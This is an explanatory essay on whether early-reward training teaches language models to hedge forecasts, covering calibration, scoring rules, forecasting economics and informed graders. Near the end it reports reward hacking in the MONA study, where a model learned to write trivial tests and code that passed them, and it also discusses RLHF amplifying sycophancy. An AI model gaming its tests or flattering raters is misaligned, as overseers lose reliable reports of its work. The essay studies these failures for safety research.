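# Does rewarding AI models before outcomes are known teach them to hedge?

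## Hedging, calibration and the timing of feedback

Developers train language models partly by having a person or a program score their answers, then making high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A sum can be scored at once, but the quality of a forecast, a piece of business advice or a judgement about which research idea will succeed only becomes clear months or years later. Training seldom waits that long, so developers reward these answers on partial evidence, or on the impression they make on a rater. This may teach models to *hedge*, meaning to answer closer to the average case, or less definitely, than their own evidence supports, although researchers disagree even on whether it increases or reduces hedging.

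Suppose a company asks a model whether a new coffee machine will sell well over two years. The model has the results of a trial in a few shops, and it answers that this is 70% likely. One quarter after the launch, a grader scores the answer using the first sales figures, and the developers train the model on that score. This is *early feedback*, a reward that comes after the answer but before anyone knows the outcome. To give *outcome feedback*, the developers would have to wait the full two years and compute the reward from the final result.

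The grader can be a person, a market price, another language model or a reward model (a model that imitates people's ratings). An *informed grader* has all the evidence the model being graded had when it answered, plus any that has arrived since. For the coffee machine, an informed grader has both the shop trial and the first quarter's sales, so someone who looks only at the sales figures is not one.

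In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the example of a question asked on 12 December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. In their simplified timeline, news of initial tests arrives in February and the flight settles the question in March. A developer can score a December forecast against a prediction market's price in December, its price in February, or the final yes or no. Much of the appeal of the February price is practical, because many forecasting questions have no outcome yet when developers want to train.

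### From reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train on people's impressions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model toward the answers that score well.

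*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used these steps to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. To save money, it had a single contractor judge most comparisons, and contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This kind of reward model records what raters liked when they read an answer. If a forecast later fails, the reward for similar forecasts stays the same until someone collects new comparisons. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and treats RLHF as one part of current training, alongside rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct mathematical answers.

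*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method for using scores to update a model. The model writes several answers to one question (64 in the original experiments). The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If the model gives the coffee machine a 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% chance on four attempts, and the grader scores them 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.5 and training favours the answers of 55% and 70%. Only score differences within the group count, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small ones. A grader that slightly but consistently favours caution or boldness can therefore change the model's behaviour substantially when nothing else separates the answers.

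### Calibration and the scoring of forecasts

A forecaster is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A single event cannot show the difference between a forecast of 0.6 and one of 0.9. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that out of 100 such events, we expect roughly 60 to occur in the first case and 90 in the second.

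*Expected calibration error* measures how far forecasts are from actual frequencies. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gaps between each bin's average forecast and actual frequency, with more weight for fuller bins. If one bin has 60 forecasts that average 70% and come true 60% of the time, and another has 40 that average 20% and come true 20% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the same 0.06 can come from hedging or from overconfidence.

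The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

It is also a *proper scoring rule*, which Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, define as a rule whose expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.6 raises the expected loss to 0.22, and reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.25. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, reporting 0.7 would have an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 only 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. A badly chosen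 scoring rule can therefore distort forecasts even when developers wait for the outcome.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. The *base rate* is how often a kind of event happens, before considering any evidence about the particular case. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives that base rate every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

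Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare forecasters of weather that alternates daily between rain and no rain. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and has a Brier score of 0. Another says 50% every day, is just as well calibrated in the long run, and scores 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration part, which measures the distance between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, and a refinement part, which measures how much the weather varies among days given the same forecast. The second forecaster's whole penalty comes from refinement. A third forecaster says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry one. This forecaster separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly but understates what it knows, so its only penalty is 1/16 for calibration.

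A model can also rank cases well while overstating its chances. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Yet for a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the model had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of the time.

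### Moderation that the evidence justifies

Good forecasts are usually less extreme than the signals behind them, and any test for hedging has to allow for this. Suppose results in shop trials correlate 0.5 with sales over two years, and the coffee machine's trial result was two standard deviations above the average product's. The best forecast puts its sales only one standard deviation above average (the correlation times the signal, 0.5 × 2), and a forecast of two would be overconfident. Part of such a strong trial result is luck, which does not carry over to the next two years, an effect called regression to the mean.

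Hedging means making a forecast more moderate than the evidence justifies. A model that has this trial result and predicts half a standard deviation above average is hedging. If trials correlated only 0.25 with later sales, the same prediction would be exactly right. To tell whether a model hedged, one therefore needs to know what evidence it had, or to have a long run of outcomes, in addition to the forecast.

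Better evidence justifies sharper forecasts, meaning forecasts concentrated on fewer possibilities. According to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025), if two forecasts are calibrated, the better-informed one is at least as sharp on average. In individual cases, though, new evidence can make a confident forecast less sharp by contradicting it.

A model can be calibrated and still hedge. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals the expected outcome given *some* body of information. A model that ignores the shop trial and reports the share of all new coffee machines that succeed is calibrated with respect to the information it used, but it is still hedging because it also had the trial results.

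### Three forms of hedging

A model can hedge by pulling its probabilities toward the base rate, by wording its answer cautiously, or by refusing to pick an answer.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater and found, in *AIA Forecaster*, that language models' forecasts tend to drift toward 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. They think RLHF is the likely cause. In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o3 was asked whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would survive the next month. It calculated from the record's 14-year life that the chance of survival in any given week was better than 99%. It then wrote that swimmers break records disproportionately at major meets, that the pool in Paris was opening for training that week, and that an update to Wikipedia, the question's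 source, also posed a small risk. It cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge" these unknowns. A major meet is a fair reason for some doubt, so part of the cut may be justified, but it moved the forecast away from the base rate and toward 50%. A pull toward 50% and a pull toward the base rate move a forecast in the same direction only when the base rate is near 50% or on the same side of the forecast as 50%.

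Their other example is weaker. Asked whether an index of corporate bonds would gain over a month, o3 noted that the index does so about 61% of the time, started with a forecast of 62% and settled on 60%. The index did gain, but one gain cannot show that 60% was too low, and a forecaster with little evidence beyond the base rate should forecast about 60%.

Cautious wording leaves out the probability. For example, "The machine could do well, though much depends on pricing and competitors" is consistent with any sales figure. To score this forecast, a grader has to guess what probability the writer had in mind, and two graders may guess quite differently.

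Ouyang and colleagues give an old but clear example of a model refusing to pick an answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replies that there is no way to predict this accurately, lists unknowns such as the density of the ball, and offers outcomes that range from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that their own instructions had caused the hedging. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, so contractors may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned this preference. They chose the prompt to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common such answers were.

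### The calibration slope

The *calibration slope* is the factor by which one must stretch a forecaster's probabilities away from 50%, or pull them toward it, to match what happened. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* how to read it in medicine. The target is 1, a slope below 1 suggests that the estimates are too extreme, and a slope above 1 suggests that they are too moderate. In one of their examples, doctors in Innsbruck tested a model for coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients. Its slope was 0.63, so its predictions were too extreme.

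The stretching works on log-odds. Researchers usually estimate the slope by logistic regression, with the log-odds of the forecasts as the only predictor of the outcome, as in *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates*. Suppose forecasts of 60% come true 80% of the time and forecasts of 40% come true 20% of the time. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405. A probability of 80% means odds of 4, with a logarithm of 1.386. The forecasts of 40% give the same two logarithms with minus signs, so the ratio is the same for both groups. The slope is therefore 1.386 divided by 0.405, or about 3.4, which indicates that the forecaster hedges heavily.

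The same arithmetic can be used to correct hedged forecasts. With a stretching factor *a*, a forecast *p* becomes *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), which turns 60% into 80% when *a* is 3.4. Alur and colleagues chose a milder factor of about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%, and on one set of benchmark questions it improved the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same factor slightly worsened the score of another group of averaged model forecasts, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so a slope above 1 can't be assumed.

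A slope above 1 also doesn't prove that any individual forecaster hedged. When Alur and colleagues applied the same stretching to the median forecasts of human superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction, the best factor was 1.72. RLHF cannot explain that result, but combining forecasts can. If several people each have part of the evidence, each is right to be moderate, and their median stays moderate even though the group as a whole knows more.

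A slope of 1 doesn't rule out bad forecasting either. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe looked at 40 papers that used the slope, and 30 of them treated it as a measure of calibration. A forecaster who overstates the log-odds of every event by the same amount has a slope of exactly 1, and so does one who ignores half the evidence but is calibrated on the rest.

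## The case that early feedback teaches hedging

The worry about early feedback is that a model may learn to predict its grader instead of the outcome. The argument has three premises:

1. The grader has seen little evidence about the outcome when it scores the answer.
2. The reward rises as the answer gets closer to the grader's own estimate.
3. Training moves the model toward the answer with the highest expected reward.

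If all three hold, the model learns to report its prediction of the grader's estimate. A grader with little evidence gives an estimate near the base rate, so the model does too, however much evidence it has.

### The coffee machine in numbers

Suppose that half of all new coffee machines succeed, and that a shop trial of one new machine justifies a 90% forecast of success. Of the machines that eventually succeed, 60% have a good first quarter, as do 40% of those that fail. The grader sees only the first-quarter result. Out of 200 launches, 60 of the 100 successes and 40 of the 100 failures start well, so 60 out of every 100 good starts end in success. The grader therefore estimates a 60% chance of success after a good quarter and, by the same reasoning, 40% after a bad one.

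The model answers before the quarter begins, so it has to allow for both results. Its probability of a good quarter is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The grader's estimate will therefore be 0.6 with probability 0.58 and 0.4 with probability 0.42, which averages 0.516. If the penalty is the squared distance between the answer and the grader's estimate, answering 51.6% minimizes the expected penalty, at about 0.010. An honest answer of 90% has an expected penalty of about 0.157, sixteen times as much.

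Under the shop trial, a model with no evidence beyond the base rate would answer 50%. A model that was certain of success should report only 52%, and one that was certain of failure should report 48%. If the evidence justified 90% for half of the products and 10% for the rest, the model would answer 51.6% and 48.4%, only 1.6 percentage points from the base rate, and its calibration slope would be about 34.

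Penalizing the absolute distance instead doesn't help much. The best report is then the median of the grader's possible estimates, which is 0.6 because a good quarter is more likely than a bad one. The model would report 0.6 whether its evidence justified 55% or 95%, and 0.4 whenever its evidence pointed to failure.

### Scoring the quarter as though it were the outcome

Developers could also leave out the grader's estimate and apply the Brier score to the quarter's result, counting a good quarter as a success and a bad one as a failure. The score would still reward honesty, but the best report would be 0.58, the model's probability of a good quarter, instead of its probability of the event it was asked to forecast.

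*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that a flexible model trained on noisy labels with a strictly proper loss learns the probability of the noisy label, which isn't calibrated for the true one. Accuracy can hide this problem because it only counts how often the model picks the right side. Forecasts of 0.58 and 0.90 both favour success, so they would get the same score.

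In the coffee machine example, the first quarter points the wrong way 40% of the time, and researchers have tested this error rate on real and artificial tasks. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) flipped 40% of the labels in artificial data with two classes, and the trained models generally became less confident. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied a small model that picks among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. When they replaced 40% of its training labels with random wrong options, its accuracy on clean test items fell by 8.7 points. The model was overconfident when trained on clean labels, but its average confidence was below its accuracy at every noise level they tried. Some of this underconfidence may come from a final step that adjusts the model's confidence, because they ran that step on partly wrong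 labels too. They also ran each noisy condition only once.

### Experts who want to look well informed

Economists have studied a similar problem in people. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their firm evaluates them subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model, in which a boss has a rough estimate of some number and wants an employee to work out a better one. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. Developers who reward a forecast before its outcome is known are in much the same position.

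Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, found that forecasters can have a reason to hedge even if nobody rewards agreement. In their reputational theory, forecasters want the market (their clients and employers) to think they have good private information. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 4%. If that evidence is as reliable as the common expectation, the honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them.

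Once the actual growth figure is out, the market compares it with the forecast to judge how good the forecaster's private evidence was. Better forecasters have evidence that lies closer to the truth. If the market expects honesty, it infers from a forecast of 3% that the evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 3%, so evidence of 4% will probably look one point too high. Evidence of 3% would make a better impression. An honest forecaster with that evidence would forecast 2.5%, so this forecaster says 2.5%.

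In general, if an honest forecast gives private evidence a weight of *w* and the common expectation a weight of 1 − *w*, the shaded forecast gives them *w*² and 1 − *w*². Here *w* is ½, so the private evidence gets a weight of only ¼. According to *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), forecasters shade their predictions because they look better informed than they are if the market thinks their prediction rests on private evidence alone. The incentive disappears if the private evidence is perfect or there is no common expectation.

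A rational market would notice the shading and correct for it. If the market knows that forecasters with evidence of 4% say 2.5%, it treats a forecast of 2.5% as evidence of 4%, and those forecasters then want to shade further. The same thing happens under any forecasting rule that lets the market recover the exact evidence, so no such rule is stable. In equilibrium, where forecasters and the market each respond as well as they can to the other, forecasters with different evidence must sometimes give the same forecast.

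Ottaviani and Sørensen construct an equilibrium in which forecasters reveal only whether their evidence is above or below the common expectation. If expected growth is 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, reporting "above" amounts to a forecast of about 2.56%. A forecaster with evidence of 4% reports "above", and so does one with evidence of 2.2%, though their honest forecasts would be 3% and 2.1%. The reported forecast is too low for the first and too high for the second, but it is right on average. Equilibrium forecasts are therefore imprecise but not biased toward the common expectation.

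An earlier paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional Advice* (1999), proved a stronger result. Even when experts can choose from as many messages as they have possible signals, they use at most two of them in equilibrium. They can convey the direction of their information but not its intensity, and if the common expectation is firm enough, they can't convey anything. A language model in this position would say that the coffee machine will probably do well, and a reader couldn't tell whether it meant 55% or 95%.

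This does not happen in every setting. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, proved that full honesty fails in almost all cases where evidence varies continuously, but can survive where evidence can only point one of two ways. If such evidence is right 90% of the time on average, experts can report it honestly as long as the base rate is between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, even an expert whose evidence points to the rarer result thinks the common one is more likely, and looks better by predicting it.

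The shading result is probably the closer parallel to training language models. A reward model that stays fixed during training can't learn to correct for hedged answers, so it behaves like the market that takes forecasts at face value.

### Why waiting for the outcome may not be enough

In the reputational theory, the market judges forecasters after it has seen the growth figure, and they still have a reason to shade their forecasts. Late evaluation alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, forecasters report honestly if the market commits in advance to score each forecast by its distance from the outcome, because they then gain nothing by influencing what the market infers about their private evidence. For yes-or-no events, the scoring rule also has to be proper, like the Brier score. A rater who waits two years and then asks whether the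 model seemed to know what it was talking about could still reward hedging.

Judging experts before the outcome is known can be worse than judging them afterward. *Professional Advice* finds that experts can't communicate any information if the evaluator never gets outside evidence about the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen also point to a model by Brandenburger and Polak in which the stock market judges a manager's investment before its result arrives, which gives the manager a reason to be conservative.

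The prediction that forecasters will hedge depends on their not knowing how skilled they are. Skilled forecasters' honest opinions differ more from the common expectation, so those who know their own skill have a reason to exaggerate to show it.

Evidence on how people behave is mixed. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2022), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran the reputational game in a laboratory and found that participants often misreported their information, even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. The 2023 version of the paper describes a simpler task with computerized evaluators, in which participants learned to give the answers that earned the best assessments. But outside the laboratory, Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of professional forecasters whose high forecasts tend to be too high, which suggests exaggeration. They think winner-take-all contests between forecasters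 explain this pattern.

### What graders see and what they reward

A grader usually reads the model's answer as well as the first quarter's sales, and a good answer explains the evidence behind it. Suppose that reading about the shop trial moves the grader's estimate from 50% to 70% before the sales figures arrive. Its estimate will then be about 78% after a good quarter and 61% after a bad one. The model's best report rises from 51.6% to about 71%, so the model still hedges, but much less. If the grader took in all of the model's evidence, its grading would not pull the answer toward the base rate at all.

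*RLHS* (2025), which proposes giving feedback with simulated hindsight, describes immediate feedback as a measure of the outcome a person *predicts*. The model's answer can influence the grader's prediction, so the model could get a higher reward by sounding convincing. This would push it toward overconfidence instead of hedging.

It is also uncertain how much graders reward answers that match their own views. If developers compute the reward from the distance to a grader's estimate, the second premise is true by design. Ordinary preference ratings also depend on clarity, detail and tone. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested for a related preference, for answers that agree with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap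 of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which covers raters in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

Some of this preference is harmless, since users are often right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. This is indirect evidence about forecasts, because a user who states an opinion gives the model something to agree with, but a model forecasting sales has to guess what the grader will think. The figures suggest the second premise is roughly true of some raters and false of others.

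### Following an incentive without reasoning about it

The premise about training doesn't require a model that thinks strategically about its grader. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of RLHF that maximizes reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

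Suppose that before training, the model answers 90% in nine out of ten attempts at the coffee machine question and 52% in the tenth. The expected reward is about −0.157 for the 90% answer and −0.010 for the 52% answer. With *β* at 10, training multiplies the odds of the hedged answer by about 4.4, which raises its share from 10% to 33%. With *β* at 50, its share rises above 99%. Training can reinforce hedging as long as the model sometimes produces a hedged answer, even if the model has no idea who the grader is or what it has seen. Hedging may be partial, as it is with *β* at 10, because training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour leaves most of its bold answers in place.

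Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The experiment tested agreement rather than hedging, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that correlates with reward.

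A model might still learn to report its own beliefs if that also earned a high reward. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) distinguishes a "direct translator", which reports what the model knows, from a "human simulator", which reports what a person would believe after seeing the available evidence. Both do equally well in training if people label every example correctly, but the human simulator does better if people make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes. A grader who sees only one quarter's sales will disagree with a well-informed model on nearly every product, so the simulator earns a higher reward.

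Experiments provide some evidence that a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels does not copy every error. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that the strong model can outperform its teacher on some tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that strong models can also inherit the teacher's errors, but it reports that they performed almost as well as models trained on correct answers once a filter had removed the less trustworthy labels. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles.

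But a student can beat its teacher in this sense and still hedge almost completely. The model that answers 51.6% for products with a 90% chance of success and 48.4% for those with a 10% chance is on the right side of 50% nine times out of ten. A grader who judges by the first quarter is right only 60% of the time.

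## The case that early feedback is harmless when the grader is well informed

Nobody yet knows how the coffee machine will sell over two years, but a grader who has both the shop trial results and the first quarter's sales doesn't pull the model's forecast toward 50%.

### The law of iterated expectations

The model's evidence justifies a 90% chance of success, or odds of 9 to 1. Successes have a good first quarter 60% of the time and failures 40% of the time, so an informed grader who sees a good quarter multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 13.5 to 1, or 93.1%. A bad quarter lowers them to 6 to 1, or 85.7%. Given the model's evidence, the probability of a good quarter is 0.58, so the grader's expected estimate is 0.58 × 93.1% + 0.42 × 85.7%, which is exactly 90% before rounding.

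The match follows from the law of iterated expectations. If a forecaster lists every estimate it might hold after the next piece of news, and weights each by its probability, the average must equal its present estimate. Someone who expects tomorrow's news to raise their estimate should already have raised it. Write *M* for the model's evidence, *N* for the news that arrives later and *Y* for success:

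E[ P(*Y* | *M*, *N*) | *M* ] = P(*Y* | *M*)

To see why, we can multiply the chance of each piece of news by the chance of success given that news. For the coffee machine, this gives a 54% chance of a good quarter followed by success and a 36% chance of a bad quarter followed by success. These are the only ways the machine can succeed, so its overall chance of success is their sum, 90%.

The law applies only if the grader's estimate includes *M*. If the grader sees only *N*, the equation does not hold, which is how the model ended up at 51.6%.

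If the penalty is the squared distance from the grader's estimate, the expected penalty is the variance of that estimate plus the squared distance between the model's answer and 90%. The model can't change the variance, so it minimizes the expected penalty by answering 90%. That honest answer has an expected penalty of about 0.0013, and hedging to 80% raises it to 0.0113.

### A less noisy target

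An informed grader's estimate can be a better training target than the outcome itself because it varies less. In this example, the estimate has a variance of about 0.0013, compared with 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for the final yes or no. Suppose developers had many launches with equally strong evidence and wanted the average target to fall within about one percentage point of 90% (one standard error). They would need 900 launches with final outcomes, but only about 13 with the grader's estimates.

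*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to human forecasters. Its rules score a forecast immediately against a stand-in for the outcome, and the stand-in has to be right on average. On data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, a squared-distance version was competitive with ordinary proper scoring rules when there were few questions, which is when luck distorts outcome-based scores the most.

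Computer scientists have used later predictions to train earlier ones for decades. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who says on Monday that Saturday has a 50% chance of rain, and on Tuesday says 75%. Temporal-difference learning immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday. The conventional method adjusts the forecast only after Saturday, raising it if it rained and lowering it if it didn't.

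Sutton uses a board game to explain the advantage of learning from the next prediction instead of the outcome. A player knows from long experience that one position loses 90% of the time. In one game the player reaches it from an unfamiliar position and then wins by luck. A program that learns from the outcome would conclude that the unfamiliar position is a winning one, while one that learns from the next prediction would conclude that it is nearly as bad as the position it led to, which is more likely to be right.

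The method can also fail when the later estimate leaves out important information about how the game reached a position. This happens if players who reach the bad position from the unfamiliar one always win. A grader who looks at the first quarter's sales without the shop trial has the same problem.

Sutton tested the method on random walks. Each walk starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row. At each square, the program predicted the chance that the walk would leave on the right. It learned from 100 training sets of ten walks each. When it went through each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, learning only from the next prediction gave the smallest error and learning only from outcomes gave the largest. After a single pass, a mixture of the two did best, and learning only from outcomes was still worst.

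Sutton also proved that, with a small enough learning rate, the simplest version converges on average to the true probabilities. The proof covers processes whose next state depends only on the current one, so the later prediction has all the relevant evidence that the earlier one had. The last prediction in each sequence also learns from the actual outcome, which keeps all the predictions accurate, but a reward model that never learns from outcomes lacks this correction.

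### How the form of the reward changes the answer

These results assume a suitable penalty. Absolute distance rewards reporting the median of one's beliefs instead of the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how misleading this can be with a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts for a volatile asset. One forecaster knew how the computer generated the prices and always reported the true expected value. Another reported 0.05 every day. The first had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the second had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the asset usually had a low value and occasionally a very high one, which put its median well below its mean.

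For the coffee machine, the informed grader's median estimate is 93.1%, which is its estimate after a good quarter. A penalty on absolute distance would therefore teach the model to overstate its confidence slightly. The distortion is larger when the evidence is weaker. If the evidence justified only 55%, there would be a 51% chance of a good quarter, after which the grader would estimate 64.7%. That would be the median, so the model would report 64.7%.

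Developers could instead give one point for naming the result that the grader thinks more likely, and nothing for any other answer. There is a 58% chance of a good quarter, after which a grader who sees only the sales figures will favour success. Answering "success" therefore earns 0.58 points on average, and answering "failure" earns 0.42. The model does best with an unqualified "success" even though it expects an uninformed grader, and it would give the same answer if its evidence justified only 51%. This reward removes hedging, but the model's answer no longer shows how confident it is.

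For a model whose evidence justifies 90%, the best answers are:

| Reward | Grader who sees only the first quarter | Informed grader |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the grader's estimate | 51.6% | 90% |
| Absolute distance from the grader's estimate | 60% | 93.1% |
| One point for naming the side the grader favours | "Success" | "Success" |

Partial credit for vague answers can reintroduce hedging. If "it could go either way" earned 0.6 points, a model with an uninformed grader would choose it over "success", which it expects to earn 0.58. An informed grader favours success after either kind of quarter, so "success" earns the full point and the model has no reason to hedge.

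### Markets that settle without an outcome

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market for questions that never get a clear outcome, such as what would have happened under a different policy. The market uses a better-informed participant's prediction in place of the outcome.

Participants arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few participants receive a flat fee, and the final forecast determines what everyone else earns. If the organizers want about 20 scored participants and 5 on a flat fee, they set the chance of closing at 1 in 25.

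The payment uses cross-entropy. If the final forecast is *r* and a participant reported *q*, the participant's score is *r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*), and the market pays the participant this score minus the score of the previous forecast. Suppose the previous forecast was 50% and the final one is 90%. A participant who moved the market to 80% earns about 0.33, and one who moved it to 90% earns about 0.37. Like squared distance, cross-entropy gives participants the highest expected payment when they report their expected value of the final forecast, as long as the report doesn't influence that forecast.

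Srinivasan and colleagues identify two temptations. A participant whose report is hidden from the final participant wants to hedge toward what everyone believed at the start. If the final participant can see the report, the person making it may want to mislead them. In one example, the market stands at 50% and the first participant's evidence justifies 49%. The next participant knows almost nothing and will believe whatever the first one reports. An honest report of 49% scores about −0.693 and a false report of 99% about −0.055, because cross-entropy gives a higher score when two forecasts agree that an outcome is nearly certain.

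Both temptations fade as the final participant gains more independent evidence. The paper proves a limit on the gap between a participant's honest estimate and the final forecast it expects, and each extra piece of evidence shrinks that limit by a constant factor. But the limit can shrink slowly. If everyone's evidence were as weak as the first quarter's sales, which point the right way 60% of the time, it would take 149 later participants for the formula to guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point. If the evidence were right 80% of the time, it would take 21. These are worst-case figures, so fewer may be enough in practice.

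The proof assumes that participants:

- are rational, care only about their average payment and know this about one another;
- start from the same beliefs;
- would report a different probability for each piece of evidence they might have, which lets others work out what they saw;
- have pieces of evidence that are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed; and
- have evidence that is neither almost worthless nor almost decisive.

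Under these assumptions, each participant does best by being honest if all the others are honest. Everyone reporting the same number regardless of their evidence is also an equilibrium, but the market discourages this by paying nothing to anyone who repeats the previous forecast.

No one had tested the design experimentally when Srinivasan and colleagues published it. A sceptical review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), describes it as closer to a method of scoring people against their peers than to a true market. The review discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which its organizers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected an ordinary market, so the result doesn't show that people stay honest when they know no outcome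 is coming. The review compares a market where traders know this to a bubble. This worry applies less to a model that trains against a fixed grader, because the two can't drift together toward an uninformative answer, and more if developers train the grader on the model's own answers.

### Approval as protection against gaming

Developers may have a safety reason to prefer early feedback. When a model's reward depends on outcomes, the model can influence that reward through the advice it gives. For example, if developers reward advice about product launches based on first-quarter sales, a model could learn to recommend steep discounts that only shift purchases from later quarters into the first. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want.

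*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from the whole task, so it reinforces an early action that sets up a large reward later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) reinforces each action using only its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in the future. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes, but it must judge the action before seeing what it leads to.

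Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes any incentive for the model to control later states or rewards. The model still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action, so MONA can't prevent one-step tricks such as telling people what they want to hear.

The Google DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better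 code.

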